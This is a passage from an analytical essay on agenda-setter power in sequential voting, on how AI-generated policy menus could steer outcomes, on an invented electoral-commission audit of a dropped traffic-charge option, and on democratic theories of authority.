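| After vote 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0 | 2.98 |
| After vote 2 | 3.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 5.97 |
| After vote 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.97 |

At each vote, two members gain slightly and the third loses everything they had, so short-sighted members would pass all three proposals. Far-sighted members would too. If the first proposal fails, Erlan has two votes left and the grant ends up divided as in the row for vote 2. Bolat and Dana each get 0.01 more in the last row than in that row, so they vote yes every time.

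A higher threshold can delay this, but only giving an individual voter a veto prevents it. If a proposal needs *q* out of *n* votes to pass, the setter has to hold at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) successive votes, rounded up. That is three under simple majority or a two-thirds rule, and four if a proposal needs 75 votes out of 100.

### Open rules and deadlines

An open rule normally lets members amend proposals, but in the version Ali and colleagues studied, the setter still makes every proposal and can also call a vote to end the process with the policy then in place. They found that the setter gets the same result under this rule as under their closed rule. That finding does not apply to a committee whose members can write amendments. If any member could propose *z* against *w* at the end, all three would vote for *z*.

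The deadline matters more than the type of rule. Suppose the committee can keep changing the policy until Erlan makes no new proposal or loses a vote. He stops if the policy reaches *w*, and if it reaches *x*, he proposes *w* and wins, so the members know that accepting *x* means ending up with *w*. Bolat and Dana prefer *y* to *w*, so once *y* is in place, the members reject any further change. Starting from *z*, the best policy Erlan can get is *y*.

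A known deadline helps the setter because members can believe that if he offers *x* at the last vote, they will get *x*. Without a last vote, he cannot convince them that he won't try to replace *x* later. For the same reason, the legislators in the earlier example of dividing 10 units could resist a setter who might return with a new proposal.

A setter does best with several votes and a firm end date. A setter with a single vote does at least as well as one with an endless process. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter without a natural deadline may create one by declaring a crisis or attaching the policy to something that expires, such as a government's borrowing limit. The deadline need not be known at the outset. When money can change hands, everyone need only learn of it three votes before the end.

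### How often majorities cycle

The theorems show what a setter could do, but the main objection is that real preferences seldom allow it. The survey of 265 collective choices mentioned earlier found cycles in only about one in ten. If current policy beats every other option, a setter cannot use two-way votes to move a majority away from it, unless members vote for something worse because of the result they expect later.

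Short menus rarely contain cycles, even when voters rank the options at random. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. The setter's favourite beats both other options in 68 combinations, so it would win anyway. A cycle satisfies the manipulability condition in only six more, or less than 3%, so a setter who offers a small committee three options gains little from cycles.

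However, McKelvey's theorem covers every possible policy, while surveys count cycles only among the few options people ranked, which someone had already chosen. A setter who can add options has more chances to complete a cycle, and a language model can write the fortieth option as easily as the fourth. The rarity of cycles in past decisions is good evidence that they are rare in ordinary menus, but weaker evidence that a setter looking for a cycle would fail to find one.

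Setters also have power without cycles, as the one-proposal model of school budgets showed.

Extreme results are also hard to reach. Feld and colleagues measure this difficulty with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line that has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. A small yolk means preferences are nearly balanced around a centre, so *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* treats the yolk's radius as a sign of how easily a setter can manipulate the result.

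Each vote can move the policy further from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. In the committee's two-issue example, the diameter is about 3.7, so the chain could reach (9, 9) quickly. If the diameter were 0.5, reaching (9, 9) would take at least ten votes. A policy that far out is also easy to defeat. If Aigul could make one proposal at the end, she could beat (9, 9) by proposing the yolk's centre, at about (5, 3.9), which she and Dana would both vote for.

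### Parties and rules

Most legislatures do not let a setter run an endless series of votes between complete packages. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes the argument that the US House rarely decides by anything like pure majority rule on the floor, because its structures and procedures limit the choices. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one issue at a time. Under that rule, the committee would stay at (5, 2), as in the discussion of separate votes.

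Anglo-American procedure usually requires the surviving proposal to beat current policy in a final vote, however many votes came before. In Erlan's example, *w* would lose that vote three to none, and only *y* could pass. This protection disappears if he can pass one bill and then introduce another, because each new law becomes the current policy for the next final vote.

Parties can reduce a setter's power if they bind their members. Bolat and Dana both prefer *y* to *w*. If they could commit to refusing everything until the last vote and then accepting *y*, Erlan would get nothing better than *y*. Without that commitment, Bolat would abandon the plan at the second vote to get *x*. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such blocs would reduce a setter's power. A party can also help the setter if the setter leads it and can make its members vote for the whole series.

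Studies cited by Ali and colleagues find that committee chairs have unusually large influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural power. These findings are consistent with a powerful agenda setter, but they do not show that chairs gain from the order of votes, because chairs also decide which bills get a hearing.

### Would AI make sequencing easier?

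Not knowing voters' preferences is a serious obstacle for a human setter. In the committee's chain of three votes, the last one depends on Bolat. If he actually wants a strictness of 4.8 rather than 5, he prefers (1, 6) to (9, 9) and votes no. The committee is then left with very lenient rules, which a setter who wanted strict ones would like even less than current policy.

AI systems could reduce this obstacle by predicting votes and redrafting proposals quickly. The discussion below is an inference from the models above and from experiments on other tasks, since none of those experiments used AI to steer a sequence of votes.

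In the trial on abortion policy, GPT-4o put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. If a model predicts each committee member's vote with the same accuracy and its errors are independent, a proposal with a predicted vote of two to one in favor will pass about 78% of the time. Three such proposals in a row will all pass about 48% of the time, so a long sequence is risky even at this level of accuracy.

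Redrafting improves the odds more. If the setter can try one new draft after each defeat, and that draft has the same 78% chance, all three steps succeed about 86% of the time. A language model can write the new draft during a break in the session. The setter also learns more about the members from each recorded vote.

These figures probably overstate the setter's power. Chains like the committee's rely on nearly indifferent voters, whose choices are the hardest to predict. Real members may also refuse to change a law for a tiny gain, or grow suspicious by the sixth draft. However, newer models may predict better than GPT-4o did.

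Members can use the same tools. A model could show Aigul that *y* leads to *w*, but in the example she already knows this and votes for *y* anyway. The tools would help her more if she could use them to draft her own proposal and the rules let her put it to a vote.

### Scheduling the votes

The person who schedules the votes on an AI-generated menu can fix the order before the first vote. In Erlan's example, this reduces the best outcome he can get from *w* to *x*. Fixing the order protects members only if they can see the full list early enough to look ahead and can add missing options, since a fixed agenda without their shared favourite can be worse for them than a flexible one. Drawing the order at random would stop the setter from choosing it. The rules should also require a final vote between the result and the policy in force at the start of the whole process, even if the proposals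 come as separate bills.

Limiting the number of votes also helps. With one vote Erlan gets *y*, with two he gets *x*, and with three he gets *w*. The limit has to cover redrafts and follow-up bills on the same subject, or the setter will start again. A limit of one vote can be too strict because it leaves no chance to correct a mistake in the text. It also turns the proposal into a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is dangerous if the fallback is harsh. One more round, open only to members' amendments, would allow corrections without giving the setter another move.

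Alternatively, members can rank all the options at once, which leaves no sequence to exploit. Under Ranked Pairs, the unanimous preference for *z* over *w* would count first, so *w* could not win. The other majorities are all two to one, so a tie-breaking rule, fixed before anyone sees the rankings, would have to choose among *x*, *y* and *z*. Members can still rank tactically, and ranking takes more effort than a yes or no vote. The extra effort is small for a shortlist of four or five options, but few people could carefully rank all 60 options on children's apps.

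## Checking whether a menu steered the result

To find out whether a menu changed a result, an auditor has to compare what people chose with what they would have chosen from a wider set of options. An electoral commission can do this before the vote, while there is still time to add an option, but an opposition party will more often have to do it afterwards.

An invented case shows the procedure. A regional government wants less traffic in its capital, and its transport department has a language model write the options. Voters choose between no change and Reform A, a daily charge on every car that enters the centre. They approve A by 56% to 44%. An opposition party suspects that the department dropped a more popular option, and asks the electoral commission to investigate.

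### Obtaining the records

The commission starts with the records, because they are the easiest thing to lose. It asks the department for:

- the brief, including any documents and settings that went with it
- every earlier draft of the brief, with dates and authors
- the exact version of the model
- every option the model generated, before anyone merged or filtered them
- the reason for each deletion, and the name of the person who decided it

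It should also compare the log with the vendor's usage records. If the vendor charged for 80 runs and the log contains 50, the output of 30 runs is missing.

If the options draw on letters or consultation replies, the commission needs the originals too. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) covers 50 uses of AI in citizen participation. The most common type, with 15 cases, is sorting and summarising what people have written.

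In the example, the department ran its final brief 50 times and kept the options that appeared in at least five runs. It dropped 30 others, including option B, a rush-hour-only charge that appeared in two runs. The department gave "rare" as its reason for deleting option B. The final brief also required every option to raise at least 40 million a year, a requirement that was not in the first draft.

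An opposition party may have no right to see any of this. It can still pay for a survey and, if the model is public, run its own briefs on the same model. That could show people prefer B to A, but not whether the department ever saw B.

### Rerunning the system

The commission first runs the department's brief again, unchanged. B appears in 8 of 200 runs, or 4%, the same share as in the original 50. This match is only modest evidence that the log and the model version are genuine, because two appearances in 50 runs would fit any true rate from about 1% to 13%. If B had appeared in half the new runs, the commission would have needed to ask whether the model had changed or the log was incomplete.

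Next, the commission asks four people who had no part in the original menu to each write a neutral brief, and runs each brief 50 times. B appears in 44, 38, 33 and 25 of the runs, a total of 140 out of 200 (70%).

It then tries two opposed briefs, one written by supporters of Reform A and the other by people who dislike any charge. B appears in 31 of 50 runs under the first and 27 of 50 under the second. Even supporters of A would probably have seen B if they had written the brief themselves.

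To find the cause, the commission removes one sentence at a time from the department's brief. Without the revenue requirement, B appears in 66 of 100 runs, so that requirement accounts for nearly all of the gap. The Good-Turing check can show whether further runs are likely to produce many new options.

### Surveying the wider set

The commission only needs to know whether anything beats Reform A, so it can begin with 30 comparisons, one between A and each deleted option. Testing every pair among the deleted options, A and no change would take 496 comparisons, far too many for a survey. The commission asks 1,000 people to each compare five of the deleted options with A, which gives about 167 answers per option.

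The commission uses this first round only to choose finalists. If all 30 options were tied with A, the highest-scoring one would still typically get about 58% by chance. The commission therefore asks a new sample of 1,000 people to rank the leading option, B, against A and no change.

Everyone reads descriptions of equal length, with cost forecasts from the same source. If the vote is over, "no change" has to mean the policy in place before the vote. Some people may prefer A because it is now the law, which would make B look less popular than it was.

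The second survey gives these rankings:

| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | no change | 28% |
| A | no change | B | 6% |
| B | A | no change | 22% |
| B | no change | A | 14% |
| no change | A | B | 5% |
| no change | B | A | 25% |

Adding the rows gives the majority relation. B beats A by 61 to 39 and beats no change by 64 to 36, so B is the Condorcet winner. A beats no change by 56 to 44, as it did in the vote, so we see no sign that the sample differs from the voters on that question. If no change had beaten B, the three options would have formed a majority cycle, and the commission could not have said that any one of them should have won.

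### How certain each figure is

For a share *p* of *n* answers or runs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A slightly different formula works better for very small shares, such as the 4%.

| Finding | Figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A beats no change in the vote | 56% | none, because officials counted every ballot |
| B beats A in the survey | 61% | 58% to 64% |
| B beats no change in the survey | 64% | 61% to 67% |
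| B appears under the neutral briefs | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| B appears under the brief used | 4% | 2% to 8% |

The range for the neutral briefs is too narrow because it treats all 200 runs as alike. The four briefs gave 88%, 76%, 66% and 50%, so the result depends a good deal on who writes the brief. If the commission treats the four as a sample of the neutral briefs people might have written, the range widens to between 44% and 96%, which is still far above 4%.

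The survey also does not show that B would have won under every voting rule. B would have won a two-way vote against A, and would have won under Ranked Pairs or the Schulze method. But A might have won anyway if all three options had been on the ballot and each person had one vote. B was the first choice of 36% of respondents, A of 34% and no change of 30%, and the margin of error on B's lead over A is about five points.

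### Which step changed the winner

The commission can now change one step at a time and calculate how often B would have reached the shortlist after 50 runs:

| Brief | Rule for the shortlist | Chance that B survives |
|---|---|---|
| the department's | keep options that appear in at least five runs | 5% |
| neutral | keep options that appear in at least five runs | almost 100% |
| the department's | keep every option | 87% |

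The brief made B rare, and the shortlist rule removed it because it was rare. Changing either would probably have kept B on the shortlist, though keeping every option would have left the department with a very long list. The commission can report that the approval of A was real, since a majority preferred it to no change, but that the selection of options decided the outcome, since a larger majority preferred B to A and never had the chance to vote for it.

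Other menus will show different patterns:

| What the auditor finds | Where to look |
|---|---|
| No deleted or outside option beats the winner | no sign that selection changed the result |
| A better-liked option is common in the raw output but missing from the shortlist | the shortlist |
| It is rare under the brief used but common under other briefs | the brief |
| It is rare under every brief, but appears in party programmes or foreign laws | the model |
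| It was on the shortlist but not on the ballot | gatekeeping |
| It was on the ballot and still lost | the wording, the recommendation, the account of the fallback, or the voting rule and order |

For the last row, split-sample tests can measure the effect of the wording.

### What would show intent

None of these figures shows that anyone meant to keep B off the ballot. A treasury may have good reasons to want 40 million a year, and an official who wrote down that figure may never have thought about rush-hour charges.

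The dates in the log are better evidence. If the first draft of the brief produced B in most test runs and an official added the revenue requirement the next day, the timing would look suspicious. A message about the need to remove B, or a private poll showing that B would beat A, would make the case much stronger. So would proof that A itself does not raise 40 million and that the department waived the requirement for it.

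But if the same revenue figure appears in a budget law from the previous year, the official was probably following instructions. An official who let the model keep omitting B would be harder to catch, because no edit to the brief would record that decision.

### What the procedure cannot settle

Like a list of criteria, a brief is never neutral. The commission can publish every brief it used and rely only on findings that hold under all of them. B passes this test because its lowest rate under any alternative brief was 50%.

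The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. People have had months to hear arguments about A, while B is new and nobody has campaigned against it. B's majority over A would disappear if 11 in every 100 people changed their minds. Polling on California's voter ID measure suggests that could happen once a campaign begins. The commission can test this by letting A's supporters write the case against B and showing it to half the sample.

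The vendor may also have withdrawn the model version that the department used, in which case a rerun on its successor shows only what the successor does. The original log would still prove that the model wrote B and that the department dropped it, but the commission would have much less evidence about why B was rare.

Surveys take weeks, whereas the reruns might take an afternoon. A commission that has to approve a ballot next month could skip the first survey and let each party nominate one or two deleted options for the second. It might then miss an option that no party likes, so this shortcut works best when the parties disagree.

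### What current rules would preserve

COSAC, a conference of EU affairs committees, surveyed parliaments for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that replied, 18 reported AI tools for drafting or summarising documents, and five reported tools for analysing legislative proposals. In November 2025 the administration of Poland's lower house adopted AI rules that bind its staff whichever tool they use.

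The European Parliament is preparing new guidelines after its officials noticed a surge in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that do not exist. In AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), the Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, summarizes the guidelines in three points: disclosing the use of AI, keeping sensitive material out of public tools and checking everything. Staff have had to disclose AI use since 2024, but members do not have to disclose it for speeches or amendments. TechCentral.ie reports that a binding rule may require changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure.

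Disclosing these three points would help an auditor decide where to start asking questions, but it would not preserve any of the five records. Chiocchetti wants anyone who reads a new regulation to be able to trace who decided, and tracing that for a dropped option would require a log of deletions.

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament adopted a broader resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133. The Brussels Times reports that it proposes adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, meaning clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. The resolution is non-binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. The committee's March 2026 draft did not require anyone to keep briefs, outputs or deleted options, and neither news report mentions such a requirement in the adopted text.

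The resolution also calls for an AI observatory within the Parliament's administration. Under the draft, the observatory could help monitor the accountability and explainability of the Parliament's own AI systems, which would make it well suited to audits like this one. But the draft gives it no enforcement powers, so it could not force anyone to hand over a log.

The *Ethical principles* of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of parliaments, come closest to what an auditor needs. They say parliaments should label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version, store data continuously for auditing and record the rationale for all significant decisions. But the last recommendation concerns the development of AI systems, so a parliament could follow it by explaining why it bought a model without explaining why it dropped an option from a menu. The guidance is also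 voluntary, although COSAC reports that Spain's parliament has modelled its own guidelines on it.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) is addressed to policymakers more generally, and its principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. It says policymakers should state where and how they used a model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only polished the language. A named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to. Policymakers should also look for perspectives that the model under-represents and bring in sources from elsewhere. Doing so might have led the department to B.

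Fourie and colleagues end the paper with their own disclosure that a model helped them collect and synthesise sources, drafted the summary table and assisted with editing. That is more than most documents disclose, and enough for a policy brief. But they do not name the model or include the prompts, so if a menu came with the same statement, nobody could use it to rerun the menu.

| Record | European Parliament's planned guidelines | November 2026 resolution | IPU guidance | CRAFT principles |
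|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | no | none reported | perhaps, as stored data | no, only how the model was used |
| Earlier drafts of the brief | no | none reported | perhaps, as stored data | no |
| Model version | no | none reported | yes | no |
| Every generated option | no | none reported | perhaps, as stored data | no |
| Reason for each deletion | no | none reported | only on a generous reading | no, but a named person must answer for the decision |

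None of these rules and proposals expressly requires anyone to disclose the options they considered and dropped. EU law already imposes a similar duty on developers who need an environmental assessment for a project such as a motorway or power station. They must describe the reasonable alternatives they studied and give the main reasons for their choice.

### A rule for official menus

A legislature could close the gap with a short rule:

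- The operator keeps all five records for every official menu and deposits a copy with the electoral commission on the day the menu becomes final, so nobody can edit them later.
- It publishes a list of the distinct options it dropped, with reasons, early enough for people to object.
- Its contract obliges the vendor to keep the model version available until the deadline for challenging the result. Alternatively, the operator uses an open model and stores its own copy.

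The records from 50 runs would be a few hundred pages of text, so storing them would cost almost nothing. The list of 30 dropped options would fit on a few pages.

The stronger objection is about privacy. Legislators need to explore bad ideas without seeing them in the newspaper, and a rule that exposed every conversation with a chatbot would push them towards private accounts that leave the parliament no record. Iban García del Blanco, a former member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, makes a similar point in infoLibre's *Bruselas institucionaliza el uso de la IA en el Parlamento*, where he says that without a regulated way to use AI, people will use it "por la puerta de atrás" (through the back door). The duty should therefore cover only the system and briefs that produce an official menu. The full log can stay sealed with the commission unless someone challenges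 the result, while the list of dropped options is public from the start.

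## What approval is worth when others wrote the options

In the invented traffic case, 56% of voters approved a daily charge (A), although 61% preferred a rush-hour charge (B) that never reached the ballot. The government can say that the people approved A and the opposition that most people wanted something else, and both would be right. They disagree about democratic authority, meaning whether people who dislike a decision should accept it because of how voters reached it.

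The result depended on the 22% who liked B best, A second and no change least. They voted for A because they preferred it to no change, the only other option offered. Political theorists give at least four different accounts of what these votes are worth.

### The power to refuse

In *Liberalism Against Populism*, Riker attacked what he called populism, the view that policy should follow the will of the people. He argued, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that all voting results are "meaningless and uninterpretable" because manipulation is frequent and nobody can reliably identify it. In his view, a vote can only serve as a popular veto. Voters can remove officials, and the prospect of removal may prevent tyranny. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* compares this to the economist F. A. Hayek's view that democracy is valuable because it lets people replace a government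 peacefully.

On this view, an AI-generated menu only has to include a real option to refuse, describe the fallback truthfully and come from officials whom voters can remove, so it can leave out B.

But voting no would not have helped the 22%. A would have lost by 66% to 34%, leaving them with no change, the option they liked least.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, shows that voters can have the power to remove officials and still have little control. Suppose an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. This system meets Riker's condition as he stated it, because removal is possible. A stricter version would require that any majority be certain of removing an official. Ingham then imagines a country where only members of a privileged class run for office, and they all want the same policies. Voters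 can remove anyone they like, but the replacement will govern the same way. A menu has this fault if voters who reject option A can expect only another charge that the same department prefers.

A defender of Riker can answer that if the complaint about B cancelled a vote's authority, few votes would have any. A traffic charge can vary in price, hours and area, and Ingham notes that when options vary in several ways and people like compromises, there is almost never a Condorcet winner. B beat A and no change, but a cheaper version of B covering a smaller area might beat B. A majority could then say of nearly any policy that it would have preferred something it never saw.

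This is a good answer to anyone who judges the vote only by comparing A with B, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to how B disappeared. Ingham also uses the argument against Riker, who distrusted referendums. In a referendum, any majority can block a proposal by voting no, whatever else its members want, while voters in an election can block only a person. So if "what the majority wants" is an empty phrase, the case for letting people vote directly on policies becomes stronger.

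### Final control of the agenda

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, judged a vote partly by who decides what is voted on. He made final control of the agenda a criterion of democracy in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). *On Democracy* (1998) explains why with a story about an association that is writing its constitution. A few members want the largest property owners always to win. They cannot get those owners extra votes, so they propose that members vote only on matters put on the agenda by an executive committee, on which only the largest property owners may sit. Everyone could still speak and cast an equal vote, but the committee would never put forward anything that threatened its interests.

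Dahl's criterion requires that members have the exclusive opportunity to decide how matters reach the agenda and, if they choose, which matters do. They can delegate this work as long as they can take it back. An AI system may therefore write the menu if voters or their representatives can change its instructions, add an option or stop using it.

On this view, whether residents could add options matters more than the survey results. The approval of A is valid if residents could have added B and nobody tried, even though most people preferred B. But if they had no way to add anything, the vote was defective, even if A was the most popular policy anyone could have devised.

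A right to add options is of little use to people who never think of using it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two American political scientists, argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by confining decisions to safe issues. Researchers miss this second face of power if they study only the decisions people make. Bachrach and Baratz described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes would show no dispute. He may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect to be alone in objecting. Residents who have only ever heard of all-day charges may likewise never ask for a rush-hour charge.

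Critics replied that nobody can study a decision that never happened. An AI system makes such decisions somewhat easier to study, because a log can record that the model generated option B and that someone deleted it, though it would not record that residents had stopped expecting anyone to listen.

Control over the agenda also raises the question of who controls the rules for setting it, and how far back that control should go. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue for public input at every stage of building an AI system, from whether to use one at all to which training data and goals the developer chooses. They accept that most people are not experts and suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent them at the technical stages. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group gets,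 perhaps through a council with expert advisers.

That would need an agenda as well. A constitution can stop the regress by fixing one route onto the ballot that no agenda setter controls, such as collecting a set number of signatures. A region can offer that route even though it cannot retrain a commercial model before a vote on traffic.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano would let citizens leave much more to others. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argues that citizens should choose their society's aims, while legislators and officials, with help from experts, work out how to achieve them. Citizens are in charge like a ship's owner who picks the destination and leaves the navigation to the crew. They need good reason to believe the crew is heading there, but they don't need to check every turn.

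If residents had chosen less traffic as their aim, the absence of B would not by itself wrong them, provided the department pursued that aim faithfully. The menu is acceptable if voters or the legislature had asked for the 40 million a year that every option had to raise. But if the department added that requirement for its own purposes, it replaced the citizens' aims with its own, and the approval of A does not correct that.

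On this view, an AI brief should list the public's aims, with the source of each, and include no other aims. Such a brief is easy to inspect, and people don't have to study 30 versions of a traffic charge.

Choosing the means often settles the aims. Suppose option A cuts traffic by 20% and option B cuts it by 18%. An expert told only to cut traffic will choose A. But a nurse who drives in for a night shift pays under A and not under B, so the expert has also decided that cutting traffic by two more percentage points matters more than sparing night workers the charge. Dahl points out that nearly all judgements about policy mix means and aims. Someone who says the government should provide universal health insurance is saying that health is a good end, that the government should pursue it and that insurance is the best means. Making that judgement also involves weighing one group's gains against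 another's losses.

Christiano's side can reply that experts should return such choices to the citizens. The brief could require the system to flag any two options that serve the stated aims about equally well but differ in who pays. Voters would then see both A and B.

The reply works for a few large trade-offs but less well for hundreds, because someone has to decide which ones matter enough to return. Voters also cannot rank every aim beforehand, since many people will not know what they think about night workers until they see a policy that charges those workers. Comparing several real options is one way people discover their aims, and a menu that experts have already narrowed to one option doesn't let them do that.

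### The power to contest

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, holds that people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person treats them well. He calls this domination. In his view, a government that collects taxes or charges for driving does not dominate people if they share equally in controlling it. Elections give them part of that control. Pettit compares the other part to editing, because people who did not write a decision can still challenge it and have it changed.

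*On the People's Terms* (2012) proposes a "tough luck" test. When a decision goes against someone, they should be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. A resident who wanted B could regard losing to A as bad luck if the contest was open, but not after learning that officials had deleted B, given one word as the reason and left nobody a way to object.

An AI-generated menu would therefore need a list of dropped options, with reasons that people can dispute, and an impartial body with the power to restore an option or order a new vote. The electoral commission's investigation would give residents some of this control after the fact. If the commission could only publish a report, A would stay in force and residents would have little real control.

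Letting people contest menus favours those with time and lawyers. A motorists' association can challenge every menu, while night-shift nurses may not hear about the charge until it begins. The body that hears the challenges is also usually unelected, so a small group might use it to delay a policy that most people want. People can make these delays worse by using language models to write objections in bulk.

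Pettit's defenders can answer that a right to contest is a right to a hearing, which is much less than a right to block. Deadlines would limit delay, public advocates could bring cases for people who lack lawyers, and random audits would help find omissions nobody has noticed. These measures cost money, and their value depends on who appoints the advocates and auditors. But unlike a bare right to refuse, they would have let the 22% challenge the loss of B without having to vote for no change.

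### What AI's critics and advocates disagree about

In an influential 2016 argument, the legal philosopher John Danaher warned of the threat of algocracy, or rule by algorithm. People expect public decisions to have good results, and they also expect to understand them and take part in them. Algorithms may produce better results by methods that people cannot follow. The more officials defer to algorithms to get those results, the less room remains for participation. Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's argument that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule.

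Danaher considered two responses. A society can resist algorithms by keeping them out of certain decisions, but it then gives up their benefits. Or it can accommodate them, for example by having people review their output or giving people tools to understand it. He doubted that either would fully succeed.

Opacity threatens a vote on an AI-generated menu mainly through what the system leaves out, because voters can't judge the merits of an option that is missing. The threat otherwise seems mild, since people still cast the deciding votes and can judge a listed option, such as a rush-hour charge, without knowing how a model came to suggest it.

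Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, want language models kept well out of formal democratic decisions. They doubt that politics is short of ideas, because open debate usually produces a wide enough range of proposals. They suspect that the consensus texts in experiments won support partly because they were vague and little was at stake. They also ask why the losing side should accept a result from a process nobody can inspect or reproduce. A majority vote is simple enough for the losers to see that they lost. Lazar and Manuali would rather use models in public debate outside government, to help citizens find information and understand one another.

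Advocates expect almost the reverse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, observes that most ballot measures allow only a yes or no vote, so a popular idea can fail because its wording is slightly off. An AI proxy that knew a voter's views could help them decide on hundreds of ballot items. More speculatively, it could answer continuous polls that offer "an elaborate menu of options", or vote on the voter's behalf. The excerpt also warns that a proxy might favour its builder's views, and that people who leave politics to proxies might lose the habit of democracy.

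| Question | AI Frontiers | Lazar and Manuali | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do voters lack good options? | Yes, because ballots are binary and rare | Probably not, because open debate supplies enough proposals | mostly fact |
| Can a model tell how a person would vote? | Perhaps, if it asks when unsure | Not reliably yet | fact |
| Is a prediction an acceptable substitute for a person's own vote? | Perhaps, if the voter trusts the proxy | Probably not, because people should engage with one another | value |
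| How much does taking part matter apart from the result? | A good deal, though some delegation may be worth it | Enough that people should not delegate politics to a machine | value |

Both sides can be right on the first question, because voters can be short of options even when people have already thought of them. Scots had discussed devo max for years before their referendum, so nobody needed a machine to invent it, but it still wasn't on the ballot.

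Proxies would not fix that kind of shortage. In the traffic case, they could compare all 32 policies, but if the department had deleted B first, the proxies of the 22% would have voted for A, just as their owners did. A longer menu shifts power from voters to whoever writes the brief and filters the options, unless the people with proxies can also add options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging democracy by its results from judging it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. Better technology could settle much of the argument about results. But even if proxies predicted everyone's votes perfectly, Lazar and Manuali would still object that people learn to live with opponents by arguing with them. Advocates of proxies would have fewer arguments left if the predictions turned out to be poor, since their case depends on proxies that voters can trust.

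### Someone always writes the options

Defenders of AI-generated menus can say that agenda control is unavoidable. No electorate can vote on every possible policy, so somebody must choose a few, and a department with a language model is no worse than one without. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about AI in government generally, that people in complex societies have always left important decisions to "a faceless machine".

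Someone does always have to write the options. But someone always has to count the votes too, and no one concludes that a candidate may count them alone and in secret. In Dahl's association, some committee will probably draw up the agenda under any constitution, but it still matters whether only the rich can sit on it and whether the members can overrule it. AI Frontiers itself says that democracy isn't working if people cannot make an institution change course when it matters.

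The argument does refute the claim that a vote can count only if the menu came from nobody in particular. It also suggests reading the traffic result narrowly. A majority preferred A to no change, which gives the government good grounds to start charging drivers. But the government can't justifiably cite that vote to refuse one on B, because residents have never rejected B.

A legislature could pass a law that lets people reopen a decision within a year to consider an option the agenda setter excluded. They would have to wait longer to reopen it for an option that was on the menu and lost. Otherwise, the losing side could demand a new vote every year.

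### What changes when the author is an AI system

Lazar and Manuali point out that a model cannot answer for its choices, which may make it different in kind from a human adviser. This difference would be decisive if the model were the only author, but a named official can answer for the whole menu, as a minister does for a text that a junior adviser wrote.

Uniformity is harder to deal with. Suppose ten towns each want less traffic, and any one drafter has a 30% chance of overlooking a rush-hour charge. If the drafters work independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. If all ten towns use one model's list, that chance is 30%. Each town faces the same risk either way, but with independent drafters, residents whose menu lacks the charge can almost certainly find it on a neighbouring town's menu. Dahl's criteria also require that people have a real chance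 to learn about the relevant alternatives, and looking at a neighbouring town's policy is one of the easiest ways to do that.

Human drafters are not independent either. American interest groups have long circulated model bills for state legislators to copy. Lazar and Manuali still expect people's biases to cancel out more than an AI model's, because each person can process only so much text. The difference between human and AI drafters is therefore large, but it is one of scale.

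Ownership matters most in Dahl's view. Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the systems governments use to gather and summarise public opinion. Their design choices affect which voices stand out and how summaries frame trade-offs, although voters did not give them that role. Weinberg compares this to privatising the machinery of elections. He still thinks the tools could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, and he blames governments' lack of skilled staff and enforceable audit rights more than the technology.

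Governments also pay consultants to draft policies, and few people think this alone deprives a law of authority. But a region that dislikes its consultants can hire others. If rival AI vendors all build on the same model, a region that changes vendors may still get its options from that model. Weinberg recommends investing in open-source public platforms and making real audits a condition of renewing a contract. A region that can inspect the system, rewrite the brief and move to a different model keeps final control of its agenda, even if a company owns the software. If the contract rules that out, a company that residents cannot vote out controls part of the agenda.
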